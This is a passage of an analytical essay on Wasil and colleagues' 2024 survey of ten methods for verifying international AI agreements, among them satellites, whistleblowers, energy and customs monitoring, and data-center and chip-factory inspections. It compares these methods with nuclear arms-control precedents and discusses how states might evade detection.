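# "Verification methods for international AI agreements" (Wasil and coauthors, 2024)

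## What the survey set out to do and what it means by verification

In arms control, verification means finding out whether a state is keeping an agreement it signed. Governments have long verified agreements on missiles, nuclear material and chemical plants. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, August 2024) describes ten ways to detect a state that trains AI models or builds data centers in breach of an international agreement. For each method, the paper gives a precedent from another field and a way that a violator might evade detection.

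Wasil and colleagues posted the paper online on 28 August 2024 and revised it on 4 November. Akash Wasil was at Georgetown University and, with Tom Reed and Jack William Miller, on the ERA AI Fellowship at the University of Cambridge; Peter Barnett worked independently. In a forum post also titled *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, one of the four calls the paper "not conclusive", hopes it will help readers navigate the subject, and asks them to suggest methods missing from its list. Later that year they presented the paper at RegML, a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

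### Why an agreement would count computation

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training is the computation that sets them. Training has two stages, as Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In pretraining, a language model learns to compress the information in text. In reinforcement learning, it then learns to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. Both stages consist of simple arithmetic operations repeated an enormous number of times. One such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP is the usual measure of a training run's size.

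Training needs so many chips because the totals are so large. In *Largest AI Data Center*, the research institute Epoch AI rates one Nvidia H100, a processor specialised for AI, at about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at low precision. At that speed, one H100 would take about 1,600 years to perform 10^26 operations. To finish in three months, a developer would need about 6,500 of them running at full speed, and more in practice, since no real run keeps every chip at its rated maximum. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers prefer to keep them together. Companies can link several data centers for one run, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes that as less efficient. A large training run therefore usually requires a large building full of scarce hardware and a large power supply, which a foreign government has some chance of noticing.

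A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which an agreement bans training or requires a licence. When Wasil and colleagues wrote, the most powerful systems had taken roughly 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch AI now puts the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times as much. It also finds that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

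Besides growth at the top, a second difficulty is that capable models now take less compute to train. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California AI law, but since June it has recommended 10^25. By the arithmetic above, a three-month run of 10^25 FLOP is much easier to overlook because it needs about 650 chips instead of 6,500.

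*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) describes this as very bad for an agreement built on computation. Forum user Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10^26 operations, and that what matters is how much computation the dangerous abilities require. That seems right, but the requirement falls as training improves. Nesov guesses that new training techniques in 2026 made each unit of computation about three times as effective. A fixed threshold in a treaty would need to be lowered regularly.

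Limits could also be based on something other than computation. Kaplan considers a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for AI companies to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text. But measuring loss requires running the model, while an outsider can at least look for chips and power lines. Computation therefore remains the natural starting point for verification between states that distrust each other.

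### The two violations

Wasil and colleagues survey methods for detecting two kinds of breach. An unauthorized training run breaks a rule about AI development by exceeding a compute threshold, lacking a required licence, or using data or algorithms that the agreement forbids. An unauthorized data center breaks a rule about the facility itself, such as a limit on its computing capacity, its location or how its chips are connected.

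The two can occur together, but one can also occur without the other, and this affects the choice of method. Suppose a government has declared a data center with a lawful number of chips, all of them registered, and the operator starts a job for which it has no licence. Satellite pictures of the site look the same as last month, and an inspector who counts the chips finds the correct number. The only breach is in what the chips are computing, so the evidence has to come from activity logs, code, an insider, the chips themselves or perhaps a change in the pattern of power use. The size of the site also does little to show what it is running. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest site could complete that many runs each month. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

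A newly built, undeclared facility that has trained nothing yet has no training logs to audit. Under an agreement that restricts only training runs, it would be legal until its first large job began. If the agreement also restricts data centers, the building itself would be a violation, and the evidence would be physical, in the form of construction, cooling equipment and chip deliveries. Routine inspections would miss the facility because they cover only declared sites.

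An unauthorized data center can give a monitoring state more time to respond than an unauthorized training run on existing chips. Large data centers take time to build and equip, so a state that finds one early may have months before any forbidden model exists. When the chips are already in place, the time to respond begins only when training starts.

### Early and reliable warning

Wasil and colleagues define a verification method as one that could directly detect non-compliance when a party is actively trying to hide it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses a looser definition, which counts any process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. A government that invites foreign scientists to tour a laboratory may well raise confidence, but under the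 stricter definition the tour counts only if it could expose a government that was cheating.

Ideally, the warning should also be "early" and "reliable". Early means that a violation is detected before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage in advanced AI, and reliable means that a violation is very likely to be detected. Wasil and colleagues trace the idea to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which a board of consultants wrote for a committee under Dean Acheson, then the US under secretary of state. The consultants asked for "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" that would leave other nations enough time to act.

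The older wording is stricter in two ways. First, it defines early detection by the time other states need to respond, whereas the 2024 version defines it by what the violator has gained. A state might learn of a secret training run before the run has produced anything useful and still have too little time to do much about it. Second, the 1946 consultants wanted signals to be unambiguous, and the 2024 definition has no such requirement. A method can catch nearly every violator and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one large facility in a hundred is illegal, and a method flags 95% of illegal facilities but also 5% of legal ones. About five alarms in six would then be false, and each false alarm between rival powers would amount to an accusation.

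The survey also does not adopt the main conclusion of the report that supplied its standard. Barnard and colleagues thought inspection vital but agreed unanimously that a ban on atomic weapons that relied on inspection alone offered no prospect of security. They argued that rivalry would wreck any system of policing so long as nations could carry on dangerous work themselves. They wanted an international authority to take over the dangerous activities, which would leave inspectors with far less to inspect. Wasil and colleagues mention a comparable arrangement for AI, a joint international project with a monopoly on certain kinds of advanced development, but only as one form an agreement might take.

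Verification covers only the detection of violations. Other states' responses, such as protests, sanctions or stronger measures, count as enforcement. The survey leaves enforcement to later work, apart from remarking that responses should be proportionate. In its example, small-scale chip smuggling would warrant a weaker response than an illegal training run.

### Why states might sign what they can verify

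The case for studying verification before any treaty exists is that states, as Wasil and colleagues write, may be much more likely to agree to rules they can reliably verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, starts from the same premise, that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether the parties can check each other. As in arms control, each side might prefer that both hold back, but the worst outcome for either is to hold back alone. Both therefore have reason to keep racing if neither can see what the other is doing. Signing becomes much less dangerous if each could detect cheating in time to respond.

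A small textbook calculation, which is not in the survey, shows what this argument needs. Let R be the value to a state of mutual restraint, T the value of cheating undetected, and D the value of what follows if others discover the cheating in time. If they do so with probability p, cheating is worth (1 − p)T + pD on average. When T is larger than D, the state does better to comply as long as

p > (T − R) / (T − D).

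With T = 5, R = 3 and D = 1, verification has to work more than half of the time. If the state values restraint less, so that R is 0.5, the required probability rises above 1, which is impossible. If R is 3 but D is 4, because the violator loses little when discovered, even certain detection fails to deter. So the argument assumes two things that better satellites can't ensure: that the parties prefer mutual restraint to an open race, and that somebody will act on a violation once it is discovered.

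The researchers first assume a future in which governments acknowledge substantial security risks from AI. They point out that key figures in the United States and China have already expressed concern and an interest in global governance. The forum post *Verification methods for international AI agreements* says more explicitly that if governments become more worried, there may be only a short window for ambitious proposals, and officials will want to know immediately whether anyone can check compliance.

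A nation that sincerely prefers restraint may still cheat on an agreement it freely joined. Barnard and colleagues argued that suspicion of the other nations is a strong incentive to start a secret programme. Good verification should reduce that suspicion, but verification that is weak or has a high rate of false alarms could increase it.

### Ten methods, sorted by whose consent they need

Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods by whose agreement they require. "National technical means", a term they borrow from arms control, need no permission from the suspected state. Access-dependent methods work only if that state lets inspectors in. Hardware-dependent methods require chip makers and their host countries to accept rules on chip design.

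| Method | Who must agree | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | No one | Data centers and chip factories, by sight and heat |
| Whistleblowers | No one | Insiders' reports of violations |
| Energy monitoring | No one | Power use typical of many AI chips |
| Customs data analysis | No one | Unexplained imports of chips and materials |
| Financial intelligence | No one | Large or unusual purchases of AI hardware |
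| Data center inspections | Suspected state | Number and type of chips, activity logs |
| Chip factory inspections | Suspected state | Quantity and design of chips |
| AI developer inspections | Suspected state | Code, records, staff concerns |
| Chip location tracking | Chip makers and their governments | Where each chip is |
| Chip-based reporting | Chip makers and their governments | Forbidden uses, which the chip reports automatically |

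The sorting is practical because a government that has no treaty with a rival can start using the methods at the top of the table right away, while those in the bottom two rows need years of hardware research as well as diplomacy. The categories overlap somewhat. For example, inspectors at a data center learn far more if the chips keep trustworthy logs, which also requires an agreement on hardware.

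To compile the list, the four researchers read the literature on AI verification and on agreements in other fields, such as nuclear security and biosecurity, and informally interviewed experts in technical AI governance. They don't report their search terms or the number of interviews, and they say the process was not systematic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a more methodical successor built around the idea of six layers, starts from an International Atomic Energy Agency framework and gives criteria for including a mechanism. One criterion allows any mechanism that would use a known "fingerprint" or resource requirement of AI work, even if nobody had proposed it for verification. The 2024 list has no such rule, so a method's absence from it is weak evidence that the method would fail.

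The text counts ten methods, but a summary chart at the end of the paper counts twelve. A table of limitations there explains the difference. It splits chip-based reporting into "fixed set" and "firmware-based" versions, and it adds national intelligence services. The addition matters more, because spying is an obvious way to watch a state without its consent. The table lists it as a way to find data centers that satellites miss and to test what whistleblowers claim. Yet it has no entry of its own in the main text, which mentions espionage only as a way to obtain data about an electricity grid. The table does give a reason for caution, which is that intelligence sources are often classified and so make a poor basis for open discussion between governments.

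Besides enforcement, Wasil and colleagues leave the design of an international agency, including its powers and how it would settle disputes, to later work. They also set aside ways to check that developers carry out required model evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities or security flaws. The largest omission is deployment, the use of a model after training. States might want to keep AI out of nuclear systems, or out of AI research that could lead to uncontrolled development, and the ten methods are not designed to detect either use. Scher and Thiergart cover deployment, as does *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Without rules on deployment, a state that trained a powerful model before the agreement took effect could keep running it for any purpose in a properly declared data center without committing either of the survey's two violations.

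## Methods that need no consent from the suspected state

In the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles without letting inspectors into each other's bases. Each side checked the other from outside, using what arms control treaties call "national technical means". At the time, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the term covered satellites, aerial photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering. Wasil and colleagues extend the term to whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Their fifth method, remote sensing, is the only one the treaty negotiators plainly had in mind.

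The wider meaning usefully groups the methods a government could start on without a treaty, but it makes it less clear whose consent is needed, because most of these methods need somebody's help. Customs records belong to the countries that export the chips or pass them on. Getting bank records requires authority over the bank, and an informant has to take a personal risk inside the suspected state. The methods also differ legally. Parties to a treaty can promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement copy this from START, the US-Russian series of nuclear treaties. A government seems unlikely to make a similar promise about citizens who pass its secrets abroad.

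Peter Barnett, one of the survey's four researchers, later helped write a draft treaty that uses the term "national technical means" more narrowly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as satellite, aerial, cyber, signals and other remote-sensing capabilities, and treats whistleblowers separately.

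### Satellites and heat

Remote sensing can use ordinary or infrared images. Ordinary images show buildings, cooling units and deliveries of equipment, and the best commercial satellites can pick out objects less than a metre across. Infrared images show heat, which chips give off in large amounts. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared especially promising because heat is difficult to mask even when a building does not look suspicious.

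*Verification methods for international AI agreements* gives two precedents for satellite monitoring, both nuclear. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what states declare, and a private group, the Open Nuclear Network, used commercial images to reveal new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur test site. A closer precedent now exists in Epoch AI's public tracker, which covers 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power supply for computing. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which in combination distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. They then count and measure the cooling fans to estimate how much power the computers inside can use. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling,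 almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. But the method gave an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, because the analysts had mistaken one type of cooling unit for another.

Epoch AI's analysts usually learn of a site from a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or an existing database. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched that county and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A state with a secret facility would not announce it, so analysts would have to search the whole country. The tracker is therefore strong evidence that outsiders can measure a site once they know roughly where it is, but much weaker evidence that they can find one without such a lead.

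Wasil and colleagues write that a state could evade detection by building data centers underground or by concealing their cooling, for example by pumping heat into a large body of water. Some data centers are hard to identify even when no one is trying to hide them. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude that undersea data centers are a comparatively unlikely way to evade a treaty, though some risk remains.

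### Insiders

An employee, a contractor or a neighbour may know about a facility that no satellite can identify. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments offer such people money, legal support, anonymous reporting channels and protection, including across borders.

The paper's precedent for whistleblower programmes is the one run by the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. For example, three whistleblowers exposed the misuse of customers' money at the brokerage firm Merrill Lynch. The firm settled for $415 million in 2016, and the whistleblowers received $83 million, or 20%.

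I don't think this precedent carries over very far.

As a domestic regulator, the SEC can fine a firm, pay the informant from the fine and protect the informant from retaliation at work. Under an AI agreement, the violator may be the informant's own government. In that case there is no fine to share, the reward has to come from abroad, and the informant may be prosecuted for espionage rather than lose a job.

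A determined state could also physically or digitally stop its employees from contacting a verifier. Wasil and colleagues propose regular in-person interviews as a remedy, but a foreign interviewer needs the state's permission to meet the staff, so this remedy belongs with the methods that require access. They list secrecy and a small organisation as ways to evade verification.

Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about informants. They expect states to sign a strict treaty only when many people already fear advanced AI, and they expect some of those people to work on any secret project. Even a carefully compartmentalised project employs researchers, technicians and suppliers. The argument is reasonable for large projects, but informants can be mistaken or lie, so a foreign government would need other evidence before acting on one person's word.

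### What an electricity meter can show

Computation takes power, so analysts can use energy monitoring to estimate how much computation a site performs from the energy that reaches it. A government might obtain grid data through espionage or place devices that measure activity on the grid.

As a precedent for monitoring energy use, the survey cites economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated. This shows that energy data can contradict an official claim, but the economists were testing a figure for the whole country. A verifier has to find a single building, and its extra 10 MW would be easy to miss in national totals.

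A site of that size can do a lot of training. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the load of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 MW, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Suppose that each performs 10^15 operations a second and that the training run achieves 40% of this rate. The time to reach 10^25 FLOP is then

10^25 / (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

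or about 29 days. A 1 MW site with 1,000 chips would take about 290 days. To finish in three months, a violator would need about 3,200 chips and a little over 3 MW. (The earlier figure of 650 chips assumed lower-precision arithmetic at full rated speed.) If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, every one of these times would be ten times as long, so energy monitoring works much better for an agreement with a high threshold.

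Scher and Thiergart respond to the survey on this point. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes, which they think is too little to reveal a secret site. A state could combine the chips at twenty such sites for one large training run. Even if this cost 30% more than training in one place, they argue, a state that wanted to break an agreement could afford it. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so the same run needs less power over time.

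Larger loads also have innocent explanations. Koopmanschap and Barten point to smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which can draw hundreds of megawatts. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would visit places with suspicious consumption, including every aluminium smelter if necessary, but this again requires access. The survey lists two ways to evade detection, masking a data center's energy use and placing it inside a power plant, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation relatively straightforward at any scale.

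An observer also cannot tell from power readings alone whether chips are training a model or serving users. A declared data center may lawfully serve users at full load all day, and can draw as much power as one that trains models. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power draw when a state is trying to mislead the observer. The survey mentions that if a known site consumes more power than its reported activity explains, the operator may be hiding a training run. This check could expose an operator who reports too little work, but not one who reports training as serving users.

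### Customs records and bank reports

Customs analysts would look for imports of AI chips that far exceed what a region's declared data centers need. The survey models this on Blue Lantern, a programme in which the US State Department checks commercial arms exports before it grants a licence, before shipment and after delivery. The comparison is fairly good because AI chips, like weapons, are expensive and come from few sellers. But Blue Lantern works partly because a buyer who refuses a check may lose the next licence, and a country that makes its own chips has less to lose. Local manufacture is one of two ways to evade customs analysis that the survey lists, and the other is using older chips.

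For financial intelligence, Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, much as American banks already report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. In the early 2010s, one such report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. Those banks answered to a government that wanted the information, but a government with a secret data center may control the banks that handle its payments. Shell companies can also disguise purchases made elsewhere.

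A recent American case illustrates how both kinds of record work for AI chips. Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025) reports an alleged attempt to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some with false brand labels. Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of a Houston company, pleaded guilty. According to court documents described by The Wire China, Hsu's company received $1.5 million on 15 January 2025 and two days later paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as the deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 H100 and H200 chips. Hsu told Lenovo that the user was an AI company in Thailand. In February, Commerce Department agents detained the first shipment when Hsu tried to export it through Atlanta.

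The bank transfers left a clear trail, but agents at the point of export stopped the goods. Both the payments and the chips passed through the United States, which had made the sale illegal and could enforce its own law. Even that single order of 2,400 chips could complete 10^25 FLOP in about four months with less than 3 MW of power, on the assumptions above and if an H200 counts as one H100.

Checks after delivery can fail too. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges in March 2026 over servers that contained American AI technology. UNB, a news agency, reports that a Southeast Asian firm ordered about $2.5 billion of servers and that at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. Investigators allege that the defendants used fabricated documents and staged equipment to pass audits.

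These cases are probably a small part of the trade. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have likely brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, whereas $160 million would buy only about 7,000 chips at the price in Hsu's order.

### How small a site can escape notice

Wasil and colleagues judge that national technical means can plausibly detect large AI infrastructure but are limited against "concerted attempts at concealment". Later evidence supports this judgment and gives a rough idea of what counts as large.

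Koopmanschap and Barten look for the size at which each detection method stops working. For satellites, they rely on Joshua Clymer's classifier, a program that identifies data centers in images. It found every sampled site above 10 MW and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample is small, and the 10 MW figure rests on this one study. Others, such as intelligence agencies, may be able to detect smaller sites. The results also don't show how many ordinary buildings a search would wrongly flag.

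However, there is a physical reason to expect a change near that size, because cooling towers become economical only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them is unusual. Smaller data centers can use the same kind of cooling equipment as neighbouring buildings. The times in the table assume the same chip speed and utilisation as before.

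| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Cooling visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

Koopmanschap and Barten also use Epoch AI's data to ask how many chips are unaccounted for. Epoch AI had located sites that held 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips and had traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. It concentrated on large sites and public sources, so the 15% does not show how well a determined search would do. Its coverage has also grown, and on 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of global AI computing capacity (90% interval: 30% to 79%). It warns that many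 sites below 100 MW may still be missing.

Ownership records limit how many chips a state could hide, even though they don't show where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That million is a very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

All of this concerns sites that nobody was trying very hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. On the table's assumptions, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes a similar view of well-hidden facilities and considers satellite images most helpful alongside inspections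 of suspect sites.

The problem gets worse as capable models come to need less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs a 10 MW site today would need a site of about 1 MW in two years, and the site's cooling equipment would look like a hospital's.

### A treaty that begins at 16 chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires far more verification than satellites can provide. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The prohibition on further training of existing models begins at 10^23. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. The 10 MW site in Clymer's study is about 600 times as large as a cluster at that threshold.

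The limit follows from the thresholds. At full speed, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, too long for a practical violation. But they would reach 10^22 in about a week, so the draft leaves some room for small unmonitored training runs. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s is more serious because it could pass the prohibited level in about a month while drawing 1 MW.

Scher and colleagues know that remote observation can't enforce such a limit. In their ratings for international verification, satellites are very useful for clusters of 10,000 chips or more, somewhat useful at 1,000, and of no listed use at 100. Power monitoring has no listed use below 10,000. They rate whistleblower programmes very useful down to 16 chips, which seems too generous. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, and only one or two people may know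 what a cluster of 16 chips is for.

The draft therefore starts with the sites that are easiest to find. Authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those of about 1,000 by the tenth day and those of about 100 by the hundredth. Clusters near the limit of 16 would take until the second year. For these smaller sites, Scher and colleagues rely on compulsory declarations, sales records that trace chips from the manufacturer, and on-site inspections.

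## Inspections and the nuclear precedents

Inspectors inside a building can count chips that satellites can't see, but they need the suspected state's consent to enter. Wasil and colleagues propose inspections at data centers, chip factories (fabs) and AI developers. The evidence that states would allow them comes mostly from nuclear arms control, where inspections have a long record that includes some serious failures.

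### What inspectors would count, read and ask

At a data center, inspectors would check each chip's unique identifier against the declared inventory, confirm that the operator uses only approved models, and add up the site's computing capacity. They would also look for signs of tampering and read records of large training runs. If the chips keep activity logs, inspectors could use them to check whether the chips had run only licensed code.

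Inspectors at a chip factory, or fab, want to know what kind of chips it can make and how many. The latest chips require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns and come from the Dutch company ASML. Inspectors who find these machines know roughly what kind of chips the fab can make, and they can use the number of machines or the floor area to set an upper limit on the quantity. They could also check a few partly made chips for features that an agreement requires.

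Inspectors at an AI developer would review code, check that the company carries out required safety tests, and interview staff about security concerns. These visits seem the least dependable, because a developer can quickly change or hide software. Experts may also disagree about the findings. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, but research into the inner workings of AI models does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

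Inspectors could visit a site on a schedule, or they could stay there permanently, which Wasil and colleagues call continuous monitoring. A challenge inspection happens at short notice when someone suspects a violation. If the agreement lets inspectors go anywhere, a challenge inspection can include a facility the state never declared.

Scheduled inspections may come too late to catch a forbidden training run. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons, tries to visit often enough to notice missing material before anyone could finish a bomb. Its visits typically come every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). But a large data center could complete a forbidden training run in a month or less, so an inspector who came every three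 months might not learn of it until long after the model existed. For early warning at large sites, an agreement would need continuous monitoring or equipment that reports between visits.

Wasil and colleagues also list ways to evade each inspection. A data center operator could conceal hardware or falsify logs, and a chip maker could conceal production capacity. A developer could hide code, or complete the work in an organisation not registered as an AI developer. Because the host has to agree to a visit, it may have time to hide a violation.

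The most important limitation is that data center inspections probably can't reveal an unauthorized training run without some requirement for chips with activity logs. This appears only in a note to one of the survey's diagrams.

### What the precedents verified

The survey's precedents for inspections, satellite images and chip tracking have a clear AI counterpart wherever inspectors checked a physical object.

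| Precedent | What inspectors or analysts check | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| New START inspections | Warheads on a chosen missile | Number and type of chips |
| START I continuous monitoring | Missiles leaving a factory | Chips leaving a fab, though they are much easier to hide |
| IAEA seals | Whether anyone has opened a container | Whether anyone has moved or altered a chip |
| IAEA satellite images | Declared nuclear activities | Declared data centers |
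| IAEA material tracking | Amounts of uranium and plutonium | A register of chips |
| Test-ban inspections (never used) | Traces of a nuclear explosion | No comparable trace of a training run |
| Chemical weapons inspections | Chemicals at a plant, and its records | Chips and records, but not the computation itself |

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, ten of these were short-notice visits to bases with deployed launchers. The host declared how many reentry vehicles, the parts that carry the warheads, were on each missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* notes that the host could cover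 the vehicles as long as each had its own cover, so inspectors could count them without seeing the design.

A short calculation shows what such sampling can achieve. If a fraction f of items breaks the rules and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a state had put extra warheads on 5% of its missiles, ten inspections would have a 40% chance of catching it. At 20% of missiles, the chance would be 89%. Chips are easier to sample because inspectors can check hundreds in one visit. If 1% of the chips in a large data center were unapproved, a random check of 230 would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. Baker gives 90% as the IAEA's standard for its most sensitive materials. These calculations assume that inspectors recognise an unapproved chip when they see it, and they cover only the chips inspectors are allowed to sample.

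START I, an earlier US-Soviet treaty, is the survey's precedent for continuous monitoring. Under START I and a related missile treaty, Baker writes, thirty monitors lived near a missile assembly plant and watched its perimeter without going inside. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a few monitored exits. An AI chip can leave a fab through any door, so the same method would need much stricter searches. At a data center, monitors at the exits would see hardware come and go but learn nothing about the computation. Inspectors would therefore have to work inside, which is more than states accepted in this precedent. New START dropped the arrangement, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

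The IAEA's main method is accounting. States declare their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check the figures by counting, weighing and measuring radiation. Numbered seals and cameras left in place between visits reduce recounting, since an intact seal shows that the last count still holds. Seals would suit chips in storage very well, but on a working server an intact seal would show only that nobody had replaced the chip.

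Nuclear material also leaves evidence that software does not. Inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and find uranium particles that a state cannot explain. Baker reports that such samples from three sites in Iran revealed undeclared activity, and finds no obvious equivalent for AI. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy to another country or delete before inspectors arrive.

The survey's test-ban precedent is weaker. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would let inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of an explosion if at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council approved. But the treaty has not entered into force, so nobody has tested these rules in a real dispute. Wasil and colleagues cite them in support of fab inspections, although searching a large area is more like looking for an undeclared data center. The treaty's sensors detected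 all six of North Korea's known tests, but they did so by picking up shock waves and airborne particles that cross borders, and a training run produces neither.

Chemical weapons inspectors visit ordinary industrial plants, which makes their work a useful comparison for commercial data centers. They tour the site and agree on a detailed plan, then inspect the site and review its records, paying closer attention to more dangerous chemicals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one state can also demand a challenge inspection of another. The accused state cannot refuse, and the executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

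Strong inspection rights have not guaranteed cooperation. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, kept using chemical weapons and failed to comply with investigations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended Syria's rights and privileges in 2021, but Russian vetoes at the UN Security Council helped prevent a stronger response. The case comes from *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper by the survey's four researchers and two others.

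### What happened to New START

The survey describes New START's inspections in the present tense, but when it was published in August 2024, neither side had inspected the other for more than four years.

The two governments agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. According to NTI, the United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022 and Russia refused. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then withheld its own. *Governing dual-use technologies* covers the suspension, so lack of knowledge does not explain its omission from the survey.

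The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) shows how the loss of access affected verification. The department had high confidence that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads and may have exceeded it by a small number. Satellites and other national technical means could not replace the inspections and declarations. The department added that even full inspections would not have removed all uncertainty.

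New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no nuclear arms control treaty in force between the United States and Russia. President Donald Trump wrote that day that the United States should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) reports that six days later Russian officials said they would keep to the main limits as long as the United States did. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

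New START is still a reasonable precedent. The two sides carried out 328 inspections under it, and the inspections ended before anyone had shown that Russia broke the warhead limit. But either side could end access when relations collapsed over another issue. An agreement between the United States and China would face the same risk, perhaps from a crisis over Taiwan.

### The more careful case for the analogy

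The survey gives a short list of precedents, and Baker makes a fuller argument. Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, goes through the objections that negotiators raised in nuclear talks and asks whether AI verification would be harder than something states have already accepted.

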